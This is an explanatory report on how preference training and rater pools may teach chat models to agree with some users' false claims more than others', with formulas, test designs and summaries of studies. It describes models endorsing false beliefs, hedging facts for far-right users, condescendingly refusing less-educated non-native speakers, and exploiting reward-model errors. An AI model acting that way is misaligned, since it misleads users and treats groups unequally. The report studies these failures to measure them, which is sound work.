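# How preference-rater pools can teach models to accommodate some users more than others

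## How preference training works, and what it means to agree with some users more

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn in stages. They first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this stage, a model writes fluently but is a poor assistant, because it may answer a question and then continue with unrelated text from web pages. Companies therefore train it further, first on example answers and then on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Training on these judgements, called preference training, shapes much of the model's manner, including how readily it contradicts users.

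The people who make these judgements are called raters (also annotators or labellers), and those who contribute to one training set make up its rater pool. Raters bring their own beliefs, dialects and politics to the work. If their judgements favour agreement with some kinds of user more than with others, a model could learn the same pattern and accept one person's mistake while correcting another's.

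### From one comparison to a trained model

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a rater's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many chat models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

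The record shows which answer the rater chose, but not why. The rater may have known the right name, liked a full sentence, or appreciated the caution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook that shares the survey's title, points out that a rater picks the better of the answers on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some rating screens also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early screen offered eight grades, which the company reduced to a win or loss for training.

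Developers next build a reward model from thousands of such choices. They take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, so that any answer to any prompt gets a score, its reward. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

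Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the first answer about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give an even split, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to both rewards would not change it.

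Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong change it most.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the chat model. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers hold this process back with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people and a chat model under heavy pressure will find answers that exploit its errors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*,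 write the ideal end point of this training as

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula for the trained model multiplies the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by $e$ raised to $\beta$ times the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the total of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The larger $\beta$, the optimisation strength, is, the further training pushes the model towards high reward. (Lambert, like much of the literature, uses $\beta$ for the size of the penalty instead, so the exponent there is $r/\beta$.) Practical training only approximates this formula.

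In a made-up example, a user writes that antibiotics will cure their flu, which is false because flu is viral. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%. If every agreeing answer has a reward one point higher than every correcting answer, the trained model agrees 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 2$. If the correcting answers score one point higher instead, agreement at $\beta = 1$ drops to 8%.

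Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The formula above can be rearranged to give an answer's reward as $1/\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a second term. That term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves only the chat model to train. Each comparison then raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the starting model. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns an implicit reward model. If raters favour agreement, switching from RLHF to DPO does not remove that preference from the data.

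### Who supplies the ratings

AI companies get much of their human data from contractors, whom they reach through specialist data vendors. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It might run for six weeks, with a batch of comparisons arriving every week. Parts of the early batches may be thrown away while both sides work out what the instructions mean.

The instructions and hiring tests determine whose judgement the data records. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. When OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tested how often candidates agreed with its own researchers and treated agreement below 75% as a reason to reject them. Anthropic hired crowdworkers, people who take on small paid tasks online, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It let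 them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and banned only a few for very poor work. OpenAI therefore built its pool to resemble its researchers, while Anthropic left more room for the raters' own views.

Users also rate replies, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or by picking one of two replies that an app shows side by side. Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects side-by-side votes from any visitor. Companies train on these ratings for some products and only use them to compare models for others.

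Other AI models supply ratings as well. An AI judge reads both answers and picks one, sometimes by applying a written list of principles, a method that Anthropic introduced as constitutional AI. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. He also says nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI judgements went into the latest models. This makes it harder to attribute a model's tendency to agree with some users more than others to human raters, since an AI judge could produce it by itself.

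### Sycophancy and the agreement gap

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when doing so conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. They measure it as the average rate at which a model endorses the user's position across prompts where that position is false.

In the flu example, two users send the same message: "I've got the flu, so I'm asking my doctor for antibiotics to kill it." The app stores a short profile of each user and puts it before the message. The profiles are identical except that one user volunteers for the Republican Party and the other for the Democratic Party. The mention of a party is a user cue, meaning anything in the prompt or the stored context that hints at who the user is. Dialect, a stated identity or a choice of topic can also be a cue. Party membership has no bearing on what antibiotics do to a virus,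 so any systematic difference between the replies needs an explanation.

Suppose the model endorses the plan in 30 of 100 replies to the first user and 18 of 100 to the second. The agreement gap on this claim is 12 percentage points. In general, for groups A and B,

$$\text{agreement gap} = S_A - S_B$$

where $S_A$ is the model's rate of sycophancy towards users with cue A, $S_B$ is the rate for cue B, and both groups make the same claims. One claim proves little. A serious measurement needs many claims and many replies to each.

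Several other differences between replies can look like an agreement gap. The most innocent is a difference in tone, as when a model writes to one user in short, warm sentences and to another in clinical vocabulary but tells both that antibiotics will not work. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a reply sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief or preference, the reply moves towards it, and the move damages the reply's honesty or reasoning, for example by dropping a needed correction. Politeness or a matching style does not count as such a move. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) warns that some tests of sycophancy miss this distinction and penalise a model for engaging openly with a view it goes on to reject. Receptiveness and sycophancy do tend to occur together, though. In the same work, simply telling models to be more receptive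 could also make them more deferential, but this side effect disappeared when the models were first anchored to their own independent judgement.

A model can also be less accurate with some users even when they state no opinion. If people who write in a certain dialect get the wrong answer to the neutral question "Do antibiotics work on flu?", Shapira and colleagues deliberately don't count the failure as sycophancy, because the user has given no opinion to agree with. Evaluators can separate the two by also asking each group's version of the question with the user's claim removed. Only the extra error that appears when the user states the false belief counts as sycophancy.

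A model can be highly sycophantic and still show almost no agreement gap between users who claim different levels of expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when a user simply stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any model was 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points within any one model.

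Finally, a model may agree with one group more because that group is right more often. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) design their method to account for this by labeling each claim for validity before grading the reply, so that a model is never penalized for affirming a true claim. Raw agreement rates from ordinary conversations can't rule out this explanation, because different people make different claims. Holding the claims fixed and changing only the cue to the user's group does rule it out.

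### Questions with no answer key

All of this assumes that someone can say which claims are false, but for many moral and political questions nobody can settle that. The usual substitute is to reverse the user's stance and check whether the model's verdict reverses too.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran such a test on 1,000 everyday conflicts, each told twice, once from each side. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The model is allowed to say only whether the narrator is at fault. If it clears both the teenager and the mother, it has sided with whoever was narrating, and the pair counts as sycophantic.

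The rates were high. Klem and Peters found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers in 82.3% of pairs through the developer API and in 43% on its consumer website. ChatGPT-5.3 showed the opposite pattern, with a rate 24 points higher on the website. A model can therefore be more sycophantic to one person than another just because they use different interfaces, even without any user cue, so a fair measurement of the agreement gap has to use the same interface throughout. The forced choice is a weakness of the test because it doesn't let the model say that neither person did anything very wrong. Some of the cases where a model cleared both tellers may therefore be defensible.

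To measure the gap using the reversal, a tester needs four messages per question. On rent control, for example, one user with cue A argues for the policy and another argues against it, and two users with cue B do the same. A model with a settled view gives the same verdict in all four cases. If its verdict matches the user's position each time for cue A but stays the same for cue B, it is more sycophantic towards users with cue A. Two messages would not be enough, because if only progressives argued for rent control and only conservatives argued against it, a model that favoured the policy would seem to favour progressives.

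Other measures don't use the reversal. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire for people or AI judges to score how sycophantic a reply seems. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had users rate, from 1 to 4, how closely a model's explanation of a political topic matched their own views, and checked whether the ratings varied with the user's gender and politics. Both capture perceptions that a forced verdict misses. But a close match between a reply and the user's views is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because the model might have said the same to anyone.

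### The hypothesis, link by link

The idea that rater pools cause agreement gaps is a chain of four claims:

1. Raters differ in how much they favour answers that agree with the user.
2. Those differences line up with user cues, so that prompts with one cue get more agreement-friendly ratings than prompts with another.
3. The reward model (or the implicit one inside DPO) learns the pattern, and gives agreeing answers a larger bonus when the cue is present.
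4. Training the chat model against those rewards amplifies the difference.

The effect requires every link in the chain. Without the second, raters' differences would blend into one overall preference, and the model would flatter everyone about equally. That link could hold if, for example, raters write their own prompts, in their own dialect and with their own opinions, and then reward the answers that agree with them.

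Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence on the first link. In three public datasets, they measured how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points for Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 for Arena's users and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. Overall, then, raters only weakly preferred agreement. But on invalid claims about morals and relationships, the margin was 23.4 points among Arena's users and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The pools therefore differed widely on claims where agreement does harm. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters, and the researchers did not sort the prompts by who the user seemed to be.

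The fourth link has the strongest theoretical support. Shapira and colleagues proved the conditions under which a reward that favours agreement makes a model more sycophantic, assuming the idealised training in the formula above. They also showed that raters could favour agreement with the user whichever side of a dispute the user takes, so balancing a dataset between left and right would not by itself remove that tendency. Their proof concerns users in general, but an agreement gap requires the reward to favour agreement more for some users than for others. The two middle links would have to produce that difference.

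## Testing whether a model agrees more with some users than with others

A test for an agreement gap has to estimate the model's rate of sycophancy toward each of two groups of users while keeping everything except the user cue the same. The tester collects false claims, sends each one to the model on behalf of users from both groups, decides which replies endorse the claim, and compares the rates. Keeping everything else the same is the hard part, and how hard it is depends on whether the cue is a stated identity, a dialect, a stored memory or a real conversation history.

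### Choosing the claims

A model may endorse a user's plan to take antibiotics for flu simply because it doesn't know that flu is viral. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore tests for sycophancy only on questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has offered an opinion. A model can pass that check on a multiple-choice question by guessing, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model still gets right after the options are swapped. Checking initial answers matters because sycophancy was consistently higher in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) on questions that the model had initially got wrong.

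When testing for an agreement gap, the tester should run this check with the cue in place, because a model may correctly identify flu as viral for an anonymous user but get it wrong for a user whose profile mentions leaving school at 14.

The claims also have to be ones the model endorses only some of the time, because a model that endorses almost everything or almost nothing will treat both groups nearly the same. The framing around a claim can push a model to either extreme. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user 93% of the time when the prompt framed the exchange as a chat with a casual friend, but on the same topics it agreed 5% of the time under a neutral framing and 2% under an expert one.

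### Choosing the cue

A stated identity is the simplest cue to add and the easiest to control. The tester puts a sentence or paragraph about the user before the message, without changing the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues refine this by sending the same message with no description, with a description of the actual user, and with a description of someone else. If the other person's description raises agreement just as much, the model is reacting to the presence of a profile rather than its content. However, few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and a one-paragraph biography easily becomes a caricature.

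Dialect is more natural, since it is present in every message a person writes. It also fits the hypothesis about raters who write their own prompts. But the tester has to reword the claim, which can change its length, its formality and how sure the user sounds. The 93% figure for the casual-friend framing shows how large an effect register alone might have. A careful test of dialect would therefore include a third version of each message, in casual standard English.

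Switching languages raises similar problems. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and its authors include a native speaker of each. The earlier work it cites had mixed results. Some researchers found more sycophancy outside English, while others found that models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English.

A commercial app would use stored memory to carry a user's identity from one conversation to the next, but testers don't control what the app stores. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give ChatGPT accounts Republican or Democratic views. Repeating statements of these views ten times left nothing in memory, whereas a discussion of abortion rights produced an entry after eight messages. The Republican persona argued against diversity programmes for 20 messages without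 producing an entry, so the researchers finally told ChatGPT to remember the view. The two accounts therefore differed in more than politics. A tester can avoid this problem by writing the memory text and inserting it into the prompt, but that doesn't test the app's own memory.

Real conversation histories are the most realistic cue but the least controlled. Two people's histories differ in topic, length, mood and much else, so a difference in the model's replies can't be attributed to any one trait. Testers need to at least compare the results with those from unrelated conversations of the same length, because a long prompt can change a model's behaviour whoever wrote it.

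### Sampling and judging the replies

Chat models generate text partly at random, so a model may agree with a message once and correct it the next time. Testers should send each message more than once, each time in a new conversation, with the same settings for every group. Klem and Peters sent each prompt to the consumer apps three times. One-word moral verdicts were classified the same way all three times in 91.4% of cases. For longer replies, the label for whether the model had softened its criticism was the same all three times in only 66.5% of cases, so free-text tests need more samples. Extra samples are easy to collect with stated identities, dialect or inserted memories, but harder with the long prompts that real histories create.

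Testers then have to decide which replies count as agreement. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, but people don't usually talk to chatbots that way. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that in ordinary prose, models often bury a correction under affirming phrases and indirect wording, and a user could come away still believing the false claim. If a model plainly tells one user that "antibiotics won't help" but obscures the same correction for another, a yes-or-no label wouldn't show the difference, but a scale with a grade for unclear corrections would.

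Nothing shown to the judge, human or AI, should reveal which group a reply was for. If the user's group comes from a stated identity or a memory, hiding the prompt and removing any mention of the user's traits from the reply is usually enough. Dialect is harder to hide, because a model may answer in the user's style.

Judges also make mistakes, and even mistakes that are equally common for both groups shrink the measured gap. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Jain and colleagues, the AI judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of replies. If a judge mislabeled 18.5% of the replies that agreed with the user and 18.5% of those that didn't, true agreement rates of 35% and 40% would appear as about 41% and 44%. The gap would shrink from five points to about three.

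### How many claims a test needs

Small gaps need large tests. Suppose the true rates are 35% for one group and 40% for the other. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each group gets its own set of prompts, the number of prompts per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.60\right]}{(0.40 - 0.35)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

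The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures the random variation in the two rates, and the denominator is the square of the gap. Detecting a ten-point gap (35% against 45%) would take only about 370 prompts per group. With the imperfect judge described above, detecting the five-point gap would take about 3,850 per group.

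Sending the same claims on behalf of both groups requires far fewer claims. The number needed then depends on how often the model's verdict on a claim changes with the cue. If the model endorses 10% of the claims only for the second group and 5% only for the first, the gap is again five points, but about 470 claims are enough to detect it. Stated identities and inserted memories suit this paired design best because they leave the wording of the claim unchanged.

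Repeating a few claims many times is no substitute for testing many different claims. Fifteen replies to each of 100 claims make 1,500 replies, but replies to the same claim tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.5, the 1,500 replies carry about as much information for the unpaired comparison as 190 independent ones. Similarly, when the cue is a real person's history, a thousand replies based on one conservative's conversations only show how the model responds to that person.

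### What models do with personal context

Jain and colleagues ran the most realistic of the experiments on personal context. They recruited 38 students at US colleges, who each sent an average of 90 everyday questions to the researchers' chatbot over two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the narrator of each post to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as agreement sycophancy if it did not hint that the narrator had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's conversations, and with a short memory profile based on those conversations.

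| Model | Sycophancy with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

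Some of the increase in sycophancy has little to do with who the user is. Unrelated conversations of the same length, generated by ChatGPT, raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of their larger effect.

Jain and colleagues found no significant agreement gap by the user's gender or politics. This is weak evidence that no gap exists. The political comparison included only 17 liberals and 11 conservatives, so it could easily have missed a gap of many points. Jain and colleagues also note that earlier work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, using similar dilemmas, found less sycophancy when the person seeking advice was a man.

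Jain and colleagues define perspective sycophancy as how far a model reflects a user's views. Participants rated it on a four-point scale in two models' explanations of political topics. Access to a participant's conversations did not raise the ratings by itself, but they rose by a quarter to half a point when the model could guess the person's politics very accurately. A model can describe a tax policy in terms that a conservative likes without saying anything false, so this result doesn't show that the model would accept a conservative's mistakes.

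Kelley and Riedl (2026) made a similar distinction between warmth and giving way in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They tested nine models with invented user profiles that listed traits such as age, education and personality. An AI judge compared replies written with and without a profile, so a score of 50% would mean no difference.

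The results depended on the kind of conversation. When users asked for personal advice, the personalised replies were warmer but also more willing to challenge the user. The judge found them more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%. In debates, where users said they strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl tested one model to check that extra text alone didn't cause these effects, and found that neutral filler had no effect while a bare list of demographic facts did.

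A model that is open to a position may still not adopt it. Over ten rounds of debate, adding a profile did not significantly change how often the model abandoned its side. The model did abandon its side significantly more often when the opponent built each rebuttal around supposed personal experience.

Kelley and Riedl assigned the profiles at random, so their main results give the average effect of knowing something about a user, across many kinds of user. That average could be large even with no agreement gap. They also compared users. When a profile suggested that the person would want validation, the odds that the judge found the personalised reply more open were about 1.8 times as high. Such a pattern could produce an agreement gap if the models also expect some groups to want validation more than others.

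### Inferred politics

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT-4o each political persona through memory or written instructions, then asked it eight questions with no single right answer. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested securing borders to the Republican persona set up with written instructions, and renewable energy and human rights to the Democratic one. A third persona, with no stated views, got answers closer to the Democrat's.

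These are differences in emphasis, and the experiment was small, with one reply per question in most cases. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also calculated the share of distinct words that pairs of replies had in common. The average was 0.30 for the two versions of the Democrat but only 0.23 for the two versions of the Republican, about the same as the 0.24 for the Republican and Democratic memory accounts. By this crude measure, shared politics made the replies more alike for the Democrat but not for the Republican. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did find consistent partisan themes when they read the replies closely, so the experiment is useful for suggesting what a larger one might find.

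Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues ran a much larger test in *AI Pandering* (2026). They had a language model play users with five political outlooks, from far right to far left, and argue with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in three tones of voice. The simulated users never stated their ideology outright, and the researchers repeated each combination of outlook and tone 100 times. According to the abstract, the chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

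The convergence figure can't establish an agreement gap, because the simulated users argued for different things. The questions that the researchers asked the chatbot afterwards, in identical words and within the same session, are more informative. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election, ChatGPT gave a flat "no" in about 60–70% of sessions with far-right users and in more than 85% with centrists and liberals. The other replies were softer but mostly not false, as they typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to nearly everyone.

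Even this difference could come from what the users said rather than who they were. The far-right users had just argued that officials unfairly dismiss worries about non-citizen voting, while the mainstream liberals had argued that such claims are exaggerated. A model that was equally sycophantic towards everyone would hedge with the first group and speak plainly to the second, because only the first had pushed it away from the correct answer. To find an agreement gap, the experiment would need liberals who also worry about illegal voting, or a matching set of false claims that appeal to the left.

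Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as a ceiling, because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They looked for a similar pattern in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. They scored the user's and the chatbot's wording from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). A one-point difference in the user's score went with a difference of 0.32 in the chatbot's, and controlling for topic barely changed this. So chatbots do repeat some of real users' political vocabulary. But repeating a word is much less than accepting a false claim, and one can't tell from the logs how the chatbot would have responded to the same claim from someone else.

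### Expertise, education and language

The cleanest comparison of users making the same claims found almost no difference in how much models agreed with them. *When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven open models of roughly seven billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions, with users who always named a wrong answer, and found that claimed expertise had an effect of at most 4.4 points. In two of the models, the researchers also found that the internal representations of the three levels of expertise largely overlapped, so these models apparently barely distinguished between the levels.

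This null result supports only a narrow conclusion. The 4.4-point difference is small next to the average agreement rate of 63.7%, but it is close to the five-point gap in the sample-size example, which could matter to a company with a billion users. The models were also small, and the test included questions they may not have been able to answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that appeals to authority did raise sycophancy. Other cues may also have a larger effect than expertise. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 experiment by Maltbie and Raval in which Hispanic personas drew particularly high rates.

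*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with and without a short biography of the user before each question. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling and for non-native English speakers. Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, and some of its refusals were condescending.

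The users in that experiment offered no opinion, so these failures were not sycophancy. Refusals can even reduce sycophancy, since a model that refuses to answer doesn't endorse the user's mistake. All three models are also long out of date, and the evidence from later models is indirect. Kelley and Riedl found that, on exam questions, profiles did not systematically make their nine newer models more likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. But they averaged their results over random profiles, and the average could hide worse treatment of less educated users.

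### Why an app and an API can give different results

Researchers mostly test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send messages directly to the model. The public uses apps and websites, where companies may add content filters, stored memories, hidden instructions about tone, and software that passes some messages to a different model. Klem and Peters compared the two routes across several kinds of sycophancy, including softened criticism and siding with the narrator. ChatGPT's overall sycophancy rate was 81.6% on its website and 63.6% through the API, and Claude's was 63.8% on its website and 45.4% through the API. Gemini's rate was also higher on its website, but by less, while DeepSeek's was higher through the API. Setting the API's randomness to zero, where the company allowed it, did not change the conclusions, so default randomness doesn't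 explain the difference. The experiment could not show which of the added layers does.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT models through the API and in the app, using 56 long conversations with simulated users who were drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app on a combined measure of flattery, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing delusions. ChatGPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Any report of a gap therefore needs to give the test date, as well as the model and whether it was tested through the API or the app.

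An API test without memory could find no gap in sycophancy between two groups of users even if the model shows a large one in its app. Memory is one way a model learns who the user is, so an app that adds it could increase sycophancy more for one group than the other. The gap would stay the same only if the app increased sycophancy equally for both.

### What a gap would leave open about raters

Suppose a well-run test found that a model endorses the antibiotics plan more often for one party's volunteers than for the other's. Raters could have taught it to do this by rewarding agreement more when the user volunteered for that party, but the text the model first learned from, an AI judge or an app's hidden instructions could produce exactly the same replies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues proposed that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe,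 and that models then learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. They had no ratings with which to check this. Checking it requires ratings that record who made them, and tests of whether the reward model gives agreement a larger bonus for some users than for others.

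## How ratings turn into agreement that depends on the user

Few raters set out to reward flattery, but their choices can still make a model agree more with one group of users than with another. This requires two steps. The choices must add up to a higher reward for agreement on that group's prompts, and training must then turn the extra reward into different replies. Shapira and colleagues worked out when each step happens for users in general. Their main theorems assume unlimited ratings, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that reaches its ideal end point exactly, so the theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

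### Which comparisons favour agreement

Some answers to the user who wants antibiotics for flu agree with the plan, and others correct it. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, can show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. When both answers correct the user, a rater may pick the shorter or kinder one, but that choice doesn't show how the rater would weigh correction against agreement.

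Shapira and colleagues combine all the mixed pairs for a prompt $x$ into a single number, the mixed-pair bias statistic:

$$B(x) = \operatorname*{average}_{y_1,\;y_0}\; \ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer, $y_0$ is a correcting answer, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The average covers the pairs the starting model would produce, so its more frequent answers get more weight. The logarithm is the log-odds of preferring agreement. It is 0 when raters split evenly, 0.62 when they prefer agreement 65% of the time, and −0.20 when they prefer it 45% of the time.

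Log-odds reverse the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 65% of the time, a reward model must score the agreeing answer 0.62 higher to reproduce this. Averaging these differences over all mixed pairs gives the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus the mean reward of the correcting ones, which is the reward tilt. So the reward tilt equals $B(x)$ if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly.

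Raters can choose agreement more often than correction and still produce a negative tilt. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers only endorse the antibiotics, and raters prefer these to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth also suggests using up a friend's leftover pills, and raters prefer it to a correction only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60)$, or about −0.09. Raters' strong aversion to the tenth answer outweighs their slight preference for the other nine, so an auditor who only counted wins would get the sign of $B$ wrong.

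The Bradley-Terry formula can also fail to fit the raters' choices. It gives each answer one score, so it can't represent raters who prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b. Shapira and colleagues construct a case like this with four answers, in which $B(x)$ is about +0.32 but the fitted reward model has a tilt of about −0.07. They also prove a limit on how far the tilt can fall below $B(x)$. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by five percentage points on average, then the tilt is at least $B(x) - 0.56$. With that much error, a bias of 0.62 would still produce a positive tilt of at least 0.06, but a bias of 0.3 might not produce a positive tilt at all.

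### From reward tilt to replies

Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes this probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is its average over the correcting answers, and $Z$ is its average over all answers. In the earlier flu example, the model started at 20% agreement and every agreeing answer earned one extra point of reward. There $p(1-p)$ is 0.16, and at $\beta = 1$ the formula gives a rise of 20 points, which matches the 40% found before.

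When optimisation is weak (small $\beta$), the change is approximately $\beta \times p(1-p) \times \text{tilt}$. A positive tilt then makes the model more sycophantic and a negative tilt less so. This prediction held when Shapira and colleagues measured tilt in public reward models.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and close to zero when it almost always does one or the other. With a tilt of 0.62 and $\beta = 2$, a model that starts at 30% agreement ends at 60%, while one that starts at 1% ends at only 3%. Stronger training can still change the second model a lot, since the same tilt at $\beta = 10$ would take it from 1% to 83%.

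Under strong optimisation, the average reward also becomes a poor guide to what the model will do, because $e^{\beta r}$ grows much faster than $r$. At $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward 3 by a factor 55 times as large as the factor for an answer with reward 1. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, 95% have a reward of 0, but 5% explain the difference between viruses and bacteria so well that their reward is 3. The tilt is +0.85, and a model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 37% at $\beta = 1$. But at $\beta = 2$ its agreement falls to 13%, because it now gives an excellent explanation most of the time.

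The reversal can also go the other way. If the rare answers with a reward of 3 agree with the user, and every correction has a reward of 1, agreement falls to 24% at $\beta = 1$ and then rises to 55% at $\beta = 2$. So a reward model that favours correction on average can still produce a sycophantic chat model.

How much this matters in practice depends on how extreme a reward model's highest scores are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the worst case, in which errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. This means that huge errors are rare, but not vanishingly so. They proved that a model could then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying very close to its starting behaviour and giving no better answers. The two open reward models they tested did not appear to have heavy tails. This makes the worst case less likely but doesn't rule out a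 reversal, since the examples above need no reward higher than 3.

A one-sided reward can also affect topics left out of training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, when answering questions about everyday decisions. The favoured side came to dominate the models' answers even on work and family questions, which the researchers had kept out of training. In both RLHF and DPO, a larger $\beta$ also made the models worse at taking the other side when instructed to. The experiment did not involve agreement with users, but if a preference for agreement spreads in the same way, ratings of political prompts could change how a model handles the same users' medical mistakes.

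### Extending the theory to two groups

Shapira and colleagues' paper does not extend its analysis to two groups, but doing so takes only one more step. The statistic $B(x)$ is defined for each prompt, and a false claim sent with cue A is a different prompt from the same claim sent with cue B. The bias for a group's prompts is the bias of the raters who judged them. If different raters judge the two groups' prompts, or the same raters judge them differently, the reward model can learn a different tilt for each group.

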